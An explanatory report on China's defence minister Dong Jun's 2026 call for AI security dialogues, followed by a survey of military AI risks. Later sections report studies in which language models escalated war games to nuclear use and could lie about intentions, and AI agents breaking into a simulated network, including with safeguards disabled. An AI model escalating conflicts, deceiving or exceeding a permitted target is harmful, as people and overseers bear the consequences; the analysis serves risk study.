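# Dong Jun's September 2026 call for global oversight of AI

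## What did Dong Jun say about AI, and with what authority?

On 16 September 2026 China's defence minister, Dong Jun, called on other countries to hold security dialogues about artificial intelligence (AI), study its risks, share experience and write rules. He was opening the 13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum, an international security conference that China hosts. Foreign press reports described the appeal as a call for global "oversight" of AI. Other Chinese officials had also spoken publicly about the dangers of AI over the preceding several days. Xi Jinping, China's leader, was due to meet President Donald Trump in the United States a week after the speech.

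Dong's appeal was the only sentence about AI in a speech that dealt mostly with hegemonism, the memory of the world wars, development and military cooperation. Its significance therefore depends largely on its exact wording, how far Dong can speak for China's armed forces, and how reporters interpreted it.

Dong did not say which kind of military AI he had in mind. *Military AI* means any use of AI by armed forces, from ordering spare parts and sorting satellite pictures to guiding weapons. An *autonomous weapon*, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the decision formally to a person. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a program that drafts a target list for an officer to sign. *Human control* is the requirement that people understand,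 direct and can stop a system's use of force. Governments disagree about how much this requires, such as whether a person must approve each strike or a commander need only set limits beforehand.

### The Xiangshan Forum

The China Association for Military Science, a society attached to the research academy of the People's Liberation Army (the PLA, China's armed forces), started the forum in 2006 as a meeting of think tanks, held every two years. From 2014 the organisers brought in serving ministers and officers alongside the scholars and held the forum roughly every year. The pandemic then interrupted it for three years. Because of that gap and the early two-year schedule, the forum was only in its 13th edition when it marked its 20th anniversary.

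The 2026 meeting ran from 15 to 17 September. Nearly 100 countries, regions and international organisations sent official delegations, which included more than 60 delegates of ministerial or chief-of-staff rank, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國防長在北京香山論壇倡議推動世界持久和平* (2026). China Military's *China urges joint efforts to address security challenges as int'l forum closes* (2026) reports total attendance of close to 2,000, including scholars and observers. Singapore sent its defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, and North Korea sent a vice-minister, Kim Kang-il.

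AI was on the programme, but not as a main topic. The four plenary sessions dealt with international order and strategic stability, local conflicts, Asia-Pacific security and the role of developing countries. Technology came up in the eight smaller parallel sessions, where Hong Kong China News Agency lists one on the risks and control of military uses of emerging technology, alongside others on space security and arms control. In a commentary in the PLA's newspaper on the eve of the speech, *聚焦第十三届北京香山论坛｜推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障*, Xie Siqiang (2026) wrote that AI had a larger place on this year's agenda than before, and pointed to interviews, parallel sessions and closed academic seminars on it. Xie works at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, so this is close to the organisers' account of their priorities.

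Xiangshan's obvious competitor is the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, has run since 2002. Ministers there give a speech and then take questions from the floor, some of them hostile. Reuters called Xiangshan a "tightly scripted rival" to the more freewheeling Singapore event in a story AsiaOne published as *China defence minister urges nations to curb regressive historical trends* (2026). At Xiangshan, the Chinese side sets the theme and session titles and supplies the opening speaker. A speech there is therefore good evidence of what China wants foreign officers to hear, but much weaker evidence of how a Chinese minister would answer a question about the PLA's own AI programmes.

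China also stands to gain from the event itself. *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Feng and Shen, 2026) cites the China Global South Project, a media and research group, on whether Beijing can turn its growing diplomatic profile into influence over international security debates, a question Chinese analysts were asking. Calling for common rules on new technology suits that ambition even if no rules follow.

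### A defence minister without a command

Dong, a former commander of the navy, became defence minister in December 2023 (Defense News, *China appoints new defense minister*, 2023). The post carries less power than its title suggests. Unlike the American secretary of defence, China's defence minister is not in the chain of command between the president and the forces. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the PLA, and its own departments run operations, training and the purchase of weapons. The ministry mostly handles the PLA's dealings with the outside world, such as receiving foreign delegations, briefing the press and sending a minister to conferences.

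Earlier ministers made up for this by sitting on the commission themselves, as Dong's two immediate predecessors, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, did. Dong took office without a seat and still had none when he spoke in September 2026, judging by reports from before and after the speech. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026), also a Reuters story, reports that China's legislature removed the generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the commission on 28 August, leaving two active members, including Xi, on a body that once had seven. On 29 October, NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026), an Associated Press report, identified the other member as General Zhang Shengmin, who oversees discipline in the armed forces. Dong could have held a seat on the day of the speech only if the leadership had added him in September and dropped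 him within weeks, which would have been major news.

(There is a small complication. The Communist Party and the Chinese state each have a Central Military Commission, and the two work as a single institution. The August decision concerned the state body, and the party had not yet publicly stripped the two generals of their party posts. None of this gives Dong a seat on either.)

His schedule at the forum shows that the job consists largely of meeting foreign officials. Chinese and Russian agencies together reported meetings with defence chiefs or officials from at least 13 countries, including Myanmar, Belarus, Armenia, North Korea and Somalia, and with the secretary-general of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Xinhua's *China's defense minister calls for joint efforts to safeguard peace, stability* (2026) reports that Dong met the Thai, Mongolian, Cambodian and Singaporean ministers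 and offered to work with all parties for regional stability. It does not mention AI, although the four ministers would have been natural partners for the dialogues he had proposed that morning.

What follows for the AI appeal? Dong could not, on his own authority, tell the PLA to stop using some system, open a laboratory to inspectors or accept a limit on target-selection software. Those decisions would have to come from Xi and the commission. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the appeal was a private idea of his. A minister with so little power of his own has every reason to stay with the approved position, and Dong's sentence sits comfortably among statements that other parts of the Chinese state made in the same days:

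- Over the weekend before the forum the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, among them a threat to the security of China's political regime, as Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported.
- On Monday 14 September Chinese authorities issued the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of AI risks.
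- On Tuesday the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and named the United Nations as the main channel for governing it. Guo was answering a question about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI development, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarises a July speech in which Xi said that AI must always stay under human control. Dong's appeal is therefore best treated as a reliable sample of the official line, but almost worthless as a promise about what the PLA will do.

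### The AI passage, clause by clause

The fullest Chinese text of the speech is in *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026), from the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Someone seems to have transcribed it by ear. Sputnik first posted its report at 09:37 Beijing time, the same minute the PLA's website posted the defence ministry's summary, and several sentences in Sputnik's text do not make sense. One has small frictions "evolving into no leniency". Reuters' English quotations from the speech show that the transcriber lost the end of a warning about frictions and ran it into the next sentence, in which Dong said that countries must "show no leniency" towards provocative acts. China.com's *董军：对霸权主义军国主义保持警惕 凝聚全球安全共识* (2026) paraphrases the missing idea, that small disagreements and frictions should not escalate.

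The AI passage is cleaner, with one similar error. Sputnik's text at one point has *xīnxíng* ("new-type") where the ministry's summary has *xīnxīng* ("emerging"), and the two words differ only in the tone of the second syllable. Otherwise the passage reads as normal official Chinese. China.com's *董军喊话防范新兴领域军事化滥用 加强安全对话与规则制定* (2026), a repost from the Shanghai news service Knews, gives almost the same words. The wording comes from press reports, not an official transcript, but the reports agree on nearly everything that matters.

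Dong began with the general aim of strengthening "security governance" in emerging fields. The Chinese phrase, *anquan zhili*, is an official term for managing security risks through dialogue, rules and institutions. *Zhili* can describe a government managing its own territory, or a group of states managing something together without any of them supervising the others. The passage doesn't use the narrower Chinese words for supervision (*jiandu*) and regulation (*jianguan*).

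He then named two worries. One was *junshihua lanyong*, "militarised misuse", which he described as latent in these fields. The phrase is ambiguous, though English translations tend to hide this. It could mean that turning AI to military ends is itself misuse, or that armed forces may misuse a technology they are otherwise entitled to have. The second reading is much more likely, and on that reading Dong was not asking anyone to keep AI out of their armed forces. The forum's session was about the "risks and control" of military applications, which presupposes that they will continue, and Xie Siqiang wrote without disapproval that AI was moving quickly into command decisions and unmanned combat.

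Dong's other worry was *fengxian kuajie chuandao*, the transmission of risk across boundaries. *Kuajie* can refer to any boundary, including one between sectors. "Across borders" is the obvious translation and may be right, but the usual Chinese term for crossing a national border is *kuajing*. Earlier in the speech, Dong used the same verb, *chuandao*, for emerging risks that pass into the security field. So he may have meant an AI failure in one country that harms another, a fault in commercial software that sets off a military alarm, or both. He gave no example that would show which he meant.

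Dong also said that all parties should *weiyu choumou*, an old idiom for repairing the house before the rain comes. The Portuguese agency Lusa highlighted the phrase, which Executive Digest's *Ministro da Defesa chinês pede prevenção face a riscos da IA* (2026) translates literally as preparing before it rains. The idiom fits his argument throughout the speech that preventing a crisis is worth more than managing one. Dong likewise spoke of AI misuse as still to come, and did not mention any case of armed forces already using AI badly, though he could easily have found American examples in 2026.

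Dong then named the fields: AI, outer space, the deep sea "and others". AI comes first, which is some sign of its importance, but everything he proposed applies equally to all three. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nuclear weapons from orbit, and a 1971 treaty bars them from the seabed, so new rules for those two fields would add to existing binding law. No comparable treaty covers military AI. A dialogue that treated all three alike would also soon face the problem that AI is harder for outsiders to observe, since a satellite or a seabed installation has a location, while an AI model can be copied onto another computer in minutes.

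Reports differ slightly on what Dong proposed. In Sputnik's text, the main verb is *gongshang kaizhan*, roughly "consult together on launching" security dialogues, which means countries would discuss whether and how to hold them. The Knews version on China.com uses *jiji kaizhan*, "actively carry out", which means countries would go ahead and hold them. Sputnik's text is probably closer to what he said, because it appears to be a direct transcription, while the Knews text is a reporter's summary, and Chinese news writers often add words like "actively" out of habit.

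The remaining requests are three nouns after the verb "strengthen". *Fengxian yanpan* is the study and judgement of risk. English accounts easily turn this into joint risk assessment, and Dong may well have intended that, since the subject of the sentence is "all parties" and the preceding words are about them consulting together. But the grammar does not require it, and each government could fully meet the request by strengthening its own assessments at home. *Jingyan gongxiang*, the sharing of experience, is the only item that explicitly calls for sharing. Any military could agree to it easily, because officers can share experience without handing over test results, accident reports or data. *Guize zhiding*, the making of rules, goes furthest, but Dong said "rules" rather than "treaty" and did not say that they should bind anyone, so a voluntary code of conduct would count.

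The passage ends with the hope that emerging technologies will better benefit all of human society, a formula common in Chinese statements on technology.

### How an appeal for dialogue became "oversight"

The defence ministry's summary that day, posted on the PLA's website as China Military Online's *第十三届北京香山论坛开幕*, omits Dong's mention of AI. It runs to a few paragraphs and lists six things that the Chinese military is willing to do with other armed forces. The fifth is to strengthen security governance in "emerging fields", but the summary does not name space or the deep sea either. Xinhua's *China's defense minister urges vigilance against hegemonism, militarism* (2026), the state news agency's English-language brief, is shorter and does not mention technology.

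This omission is the best available evidence of how much the appeal mattered to the people who wrote the speech. They had a chance to raise AI with the world's press but talked about militarism instead, which Reuters took as veiled criticism of Japan. A government launching an AI initiative would normally name it in its own press release, although summaries always drop detail and any Chinese official would understand "emerging fields" to include AI.

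Foreign editors reversed the emphasis in their headlines. Vedomosti, in Moscow, ran *Министр обороны Китая призвал страны усилить контроль над ИИ* (2026), in which the minister urges countries to strengthen *kontrol'* over AI. The Russian word covers checking and supervision as well as command, so "oversight" is a fair English equivalent. Lusa chose "prevention". CNA, in Singapore, emphasised dialogue in *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026), and Hürriyet Daily News, in Turkey, emphasised cooperation in *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*.

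CNA's word is the closest to the Chinese. "Cooperation" is loose but harmless. "Oversight" and "control" are misleading because they suggest that someone would have the standing to examine what armed forces are doing with AI and to object, and Dong proposed no such body or power. A reader who saw only the word "oversight" might think China had offered to let others examine its military AI if it could examine theirs. Dong's proposal would leave every armed force free to show as much or as little as it liked.

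The coverage also linked Dong's appeal to rivalry with the United States, which he did not name in the AI passage. Vedomosti's summary line connected the appeal to a technology that sharpens competition with Washington. Hürriyet Daily News set his remarks beside those of the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had told Congress the day before that the United States should preserve its lead over China and restrict other countries' access to advanced chips. This is reasonable context for judging the prospects of AI rules, but according to Reuters, Dong avoided direct criticism of the United States throughout the speech, as some analysts had predicted.

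### What Dong left out

Reuters wrote that Dong called for a fresher and more equal way of resolving international tension but "offered few specifics", and that he kept close to long-held Chinese positions. On AI, he put forward no draft text and no deadline. He did not say where the dialogues should take place, who should convene them, or how many governments should take part. He proposed no inspections and no other way for countries to check one another's compliance. He also did not mention autonomous weapons, decision-support systems or human control, although Xi had raised human control two months before.

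Dong also did not commit the PLA to anything specific on AI. The closest he came was to say, in the ministry's wording, that the Chinese military is "willing" to work with others on emerging fields. In the same part of the speech, according to Sputnik's text, he said the Chinese military would do all it could to help with natural disasters and would join in relief, early warning, emergency response and humanitarian rescue. The subject of his sentence on AI was "all parties" rather than the Chinese military, and he made no similar offer on the PLA's behalf.

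Dong's passage on AI was vague, but opening speeches at conferences rarely contain draft treaties, and other ministers would probably have been just as vague. A general invitation in front of some 60 ministers and service chiefs is a normal way for a government to begin if it wants talks. Vagueness is also useful in diplomacy, because no state has to reject a proposal that contains no specific demands. Readers therefore cannot tell from the speech alone whether Dong was making an early move in a negotiation or just being polite.

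### Earlier speeches and other voices

Dong's opening speeches at the two previous forums give some indication of whether the appeal was new for him. Foreign coverage of his September 2024 speech centred on his call for negotiations over Ukraine and Gaza. *Minister calls for stronger efforts to defend peace* (Jiang, 2025) reported that in September 2025 he warned against "repackaged" hegemonism and spoke of the lessons of the Second World War. *Defence chief Dong Jun calls for global unity* (RTHK, 2025) quotes him that year on "new threats and challenges" and on a world "defined by the rule of the jungle".

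The lack of any mention of AI in news reports on Dong's earlier speeches is weak evidence that he first raised it in 2026. Such reports tend to keep the geopolitics and drop the paragraph on technology, and Xinhua's brief on the 2026 speech leaves out AI even though he discussed it. The themes surrounding the AI passage, above all hegemonism, carried over from 2025 almost unchanged, which fits Reuters's remark about long-held positions. It remains unclear whether he had asked for AI dialogues before.

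Speakers at earlier forums had discussed AI, and some had asked for more than Dong did. According to Xie Siqiang, Gilles Carbonnier, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called at a previous meeting for a binding international mechanism on technologies such as AI, to keep lethal autonomous weapons under effective human control. Xie also cites Lampros Stergioulas, who compared the threat from militarised AI to that from nuclear weapons and wanted international agreements and transparent governance to contain it. Xie calls Stergioulas a UNESCO expert, but Feng and Shen identify him more precisely as a professor of data science at The Hague University of Applied Sciences who holds a UNESCO chair in AI. Such chairs are university posts, and their holders do not speak for UNESCO.

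Xie concluded that participants in those earlier forums, despite their differences, had reached a basic consensus that military AI must not fall into disorder and must remain under human control and within effective international rules. This is weak evidence of what they agreed, because a PLA researcher's report in the PLA's newspaper mainly shows what the hosts wanted to take from those meetings. The commentary is more interesting for the two dangers Xie was willing to name in print, which are more concrete than anything in Dong's passage. He wrote that biased data may magnify a strategic misjudgement and that an autonomous system out of control may escalate a conflict.

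Most public accounts of the 2026 sessions come from Chinese state media, and they tend to report agreement. Stergioulas, attending the Xiangshan forum for the third time, told the Global Times that the world needed more platforms like it for dialogue. The former Japanese prime minister Yukio Hatoyama also praised the forum, as a place where officers, diplomats and scholars can exchange views while frank dialogue is becoming rarer. Three days after the forum closed, Xie Luying (2026) published *第十三届北京香山论坛|与会人士呼吁凝聚共识，推动人工智能向善发展*, a report headlined with participants' calls for consensus and for the development of "AI for good". The PLA newspaper had used the same slogan in the title of its commentary before the forum opened. Sputnik lists "AI and future war" among the topics delegates debated, alongside relations between China and the United States, Ukraine and the Middle East.

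## What can go wrong when armed forces use AI?

Dong gave no example of the "militarised misuse" he wanted countries to prevent. Xie Siqiang named two plausible dangers, biased data and autonomous systems out of control, but left out the most ordinary one, in which software identifies the wrong building as a target and a hurried officer approves it. Researchers also worry about crises that move faster than leaders can follow, AI in nuclear warning and command, and AI-run cyber operations that spread past their target. The evidence on wrong targets includes a real strike on a school, but the evidence on escalation comes mainly from war games, and there is little public evidence on nuclear command beyond argument.

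### Wrong targets

A target recogniser is a program that has learned from labelled pictures to recognise objects such as missile launchers. It scores each object in view and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that people set. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also makes the program mistake more lorries for launchers. Mistakes become more common when the scene differs from the training pictures, for instance because of snow, camouflage or an unfamiliar kind of farm vehicle.

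When targets are rare, most of the alarms raised by even a very good AI system for recognising targets can be false. Suppose a system finds 99% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. An armed force uses it to scan 10,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. The system will flag about 10 real targets and about 100 other objects (1% of 9,990). About 91% of its alarms would therefore be false, even though its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate.

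The result depends heavily on how common targets are. If 100 of the 10,000 objects were targets, half the alarms would be right, and with 1,000 targets about 92% would be. The same software could therefore do well in a trial against an armoured column and badly over a town. With only 10 targets present, the recogniser would have to flag about one harmless object in 9,000, instead of one in 100, to get nine alarms in ten right.

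A person who spent ten seconds on each of those 110 alarms would finish in about 18 minutes. If the reviewer approved everything, the force would attack about 100 wrong objects along with the 10 real targets. If the reviewer judged nine alarms in ten correctly, they would approve about 9 of the real targets and about 10 of the false ones, so more than half of the approved attacks would still be mistakes.

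Even that is probably generous, because it assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. The reviewer is often looking at the same blurry picture that the software misread. A newer photograph, a different sensor or somebody who knows the neighbourhood would help much more than a second glance, but each takes longer than ten seconds.

(These numbers are an illustration and don't describe any system in service. Armed forces usually narrow the search first, which raises the share of real targets, and they combine several sources. But they rarely publish error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much better the real figures are.)

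### Deferring to the machine

Psychologists call over-reliance on automated advice *automation bias*. People may act on a wrong alert, or fail to act because no alert came. The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. A reviewer who has just dismissed nine false alarms in a row may well dismiss a tenth alarm that is real.

Automation bias can persist even as software improves. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. People stop checking something that is nearly always right. The total number of mistakes may still fall, but a person is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

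In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested how much 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, defer to advice (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. In each of ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022.

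They then looked at easier rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the source had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to them.

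This is moderately good news for armed forces, because training may help. But the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the kind of person who goes to West Point. The two groups are also hard to compare. During practice on a two-way choice, the cadets got 77% right and the civilians only 52%, which is close to guessing, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. And if officers trust a system because they are told it has passed its tests, an exaggerated or outdated test report would mislead the officers who are being careful.

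The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. It acknowledges that some of these rejections may reflect people's confidence in their first answer rather than distrust of AI.

A simpler explanation seems to be that the 45% includes people who already agreed with the AI's advice and had nothing to change. The number of rounds in the analysis nearly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

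Cadets in a classroom also don't face the pressures of an operations centre at the end of a night shift, where a commander is waiting and staff fear letting an enemy escape. Staff there may be under orders to accept every recommendation above a certain score, in which case their own scepticism makes little difference. Kahn and colleagues raise this possibility and mention Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports described operators with only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. In the alarm example, this would be like commanders choosing the threshold.

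### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* appeared in September.

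The main account of what caused the strike on an Iranian school comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a partisan newsletter, lists the causes as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Its headline goes too far, since AI is one cause among several and the Pentagon has published no finding. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, recommended the school site as a target. In India, Mathrubhumi's *മിനാബ് സ്‌കൂളിലെ കൂട്ടക്കൊല* (2026) gave similar causes, but it probably relied on the same investigation and so adds little confirmation.

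The companies involved have said less. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven was reportedly running Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. Both companies have an obvious interest in avoiding blame. Amodei's statement leaves open whether Claude did nothing or, for example, summarised the file on the school.

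David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but human approval doesn't guarantee careful review. A person can approve a strike after studying fresh photographs for an hour or after looking at a line on a list for a few seconds.

If the press accounts are correct, this failure was different from the one in the alarm example. The software could have caused it without mistaking one object for another, by working correctly from an old record that marked the site as military and passing the error on to people who had too little time, or too few colleagues, to check it. An analyst with a paper file could have made the same mistake, but AI would have made it worse, mainly through speed. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to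 Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Several things remain unknown:

- whether Maven first proposed the site or only carried forward a target that people had already chosen
- what the reviewers saw, and how long they spent on it
- whether anyone had a newer image that showed a school
- whether Claude had any part in it
- whether a slower process without AI would have caught the error.

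The Pentagon could probably answer most of these questions. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike but that the results had not yet been released. Newsweek reported the same on 26 November.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of "semi-autonomous warfare" in the Minab school strike. The comparison is loose, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that a weapon chose the school by itself. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike.

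### Can AI make force more precise?

Defenders of military AI reply that people make terrible targeting mistakes without help from software. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. If the crew had trusted the system, everyone on the airliner would have lived.

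The argument applies to some extent to Minab too. Software can compare thousands of satellite pictures and flag a building that has changed since the last inspection, or exclude a target whose newest photograph is years old. The Yeshiva World reported that after the strike, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

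There is better evidence that AI saves labour. Before 2026 an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. That doesn't show that fewer civilians die. A commander can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack many more targets. Attacking more targets could raise the number of civilian deaths even if the error rate per strike fell. For example, halving the error rate while striking four times as many targets would double the number of mistaken strikes.

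The argument that AI makes strikes more precise is plausible but largely unproven. Settling it would require figures on mistaken strikes in comparable operations with and without AI, which neither the Vincennes case nor the staffing figures provide.

### Escalation faster than leaders can follow

A crisis escalates when each side answers the other's moves with something stronger. AI could speed this up by detecting troop movements and drafting responses sooner. Each government knows that its rival is using similar tools, so waiting begins to look dangerous. That leaves less time for the two sides to call each other, or to discover that an apparent attack was an accident. Aggressive advice also does more harm because officials have less time to question it.

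Researchers have tested this last step with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

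In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and they could lie. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that replaced the chosen move with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

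In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and 76% of games reached strategic nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

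GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different crisis stories, so the design can't fully separate their effects. Still, a test without deadlines would have made the model look much safer than it did with them.

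The 95% figure for nuclear use may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. It seems to count any choice at or above a certain step on the ladder, and those steps include threats as well as attacks. Claude described one of those threats as "staying below actual nuclear use".

More importantly, the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also told the player that the opportunity might not come again. A human who wanted to win might have played in much the same way, and Payne had no human players for comparison. (A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others did compare models with national-security experts in a US–China war game, and found the models more aggressive.)

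*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) used a different design and had very different results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 short scenarios and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend one of a few fixed options. They varied the decision-maker's country and some of the wording, shuffled the options, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, from 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

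Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap between 95% and 2%. Part of the gap comes from how nuclear use was counted. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each, and if each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent that retaliates.

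Jensen and colleagues' more worrying finding is that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked the same question twice could get a nuclear threat the first time and restraint the second. Models also chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The developer's nationality was a poor guide to how often a model chose nuclear options, because the models with the highest and lowest rates, GLM and ERNIE, are both Chinese.

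There are good reasons to doubt that these results would carry over directly to a real command. A real leader has advisers, allies and lawyers, can ask for more information, and knows that people will die. An armed force would also give a model its own instructions and documents, which could change the model's behaviour in either direction, and would probably use a newer model than any in these studies. I think the experiments are a poor guide to how often a real crisis would turn nuclear, but they are a good reason to test any advisory system repeatedly and under a deadline before relying on it.

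### Nuclear warning and command

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China and the United States, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements cover the final decision, but before a leader makes it, satellites and radars have to detect a possible launch, software and officers have to judge what it is, and staff have to prepare options. AI could introduce an error at each of these steps even if a human still gives the order.

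Alarms are more likely to be false in nuclear warning because real nuclear attacks are so rare. A warning program that examined a million harmless events a year and misjudged one in a million would raise about one false alarm a year, and in a year without an attack every alarm would be false. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train the program on, so they have to rely on tests, simulations and data from conventional missile attacks.

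In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion, or it might have given him a confident, well-written assessment that the attack was real. The second case would again risk automation bias, but with only minutes to decide and far more at stake.

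An adversary could also feed false data into a warning system or break into the network that carries its messages. Even an intrusion meant only for spying could look like preparation for a first strike, because a government that finds intruders in its warning network can't easily tell whether they intend to spy or to disable it.

Some governments may be tempted to automate more than they admit. Payne cites experimental work by Jacob Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) that found nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by automated systems, because humans have less room to back down. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might find that attractive.

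It is hard to judge from public sources how close any of this is to happening. Kahn and colleagues list nuclear command and control among the areas in which armed forces are integrating algorithms, but that could mean anything from scheduling maintenance to assessing an attack. Modern AI has not caused any publicly known nuclear alarm.

### Cyber operations that spread

In an AI-run cyber operation, people give a goal and some initial access to an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions by itself. The agent looks for weaknesses, collects passwords and moves from one machine to the next. Networks are connected through suppliers, shared accounts and cloud services, so the easiest route to a military target may run through a hospital's software provider. The agent may misjudge which systems are part of the permitted target, and it can take hundreds of steps while its operators are still reading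 the log of the first few.

Cyber weapons could spread too far even before modern AI. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, entered Ukraine through accounting software and crippled companies around the world. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, but an AI agent can look for a new way in when the first one fails, which makes it more useful to an attacker and harder to confine.

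AI agents can now break into well-defended simulated networks. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, made by the American company OpenAI, broke in without human help in all 12 runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a cost of $429, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

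The test favoured the models in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A military network with alert defenders would presumably be harder than Zero Energy. But an operation that spreads by accident is likely to reach a weaker network than its intended target.

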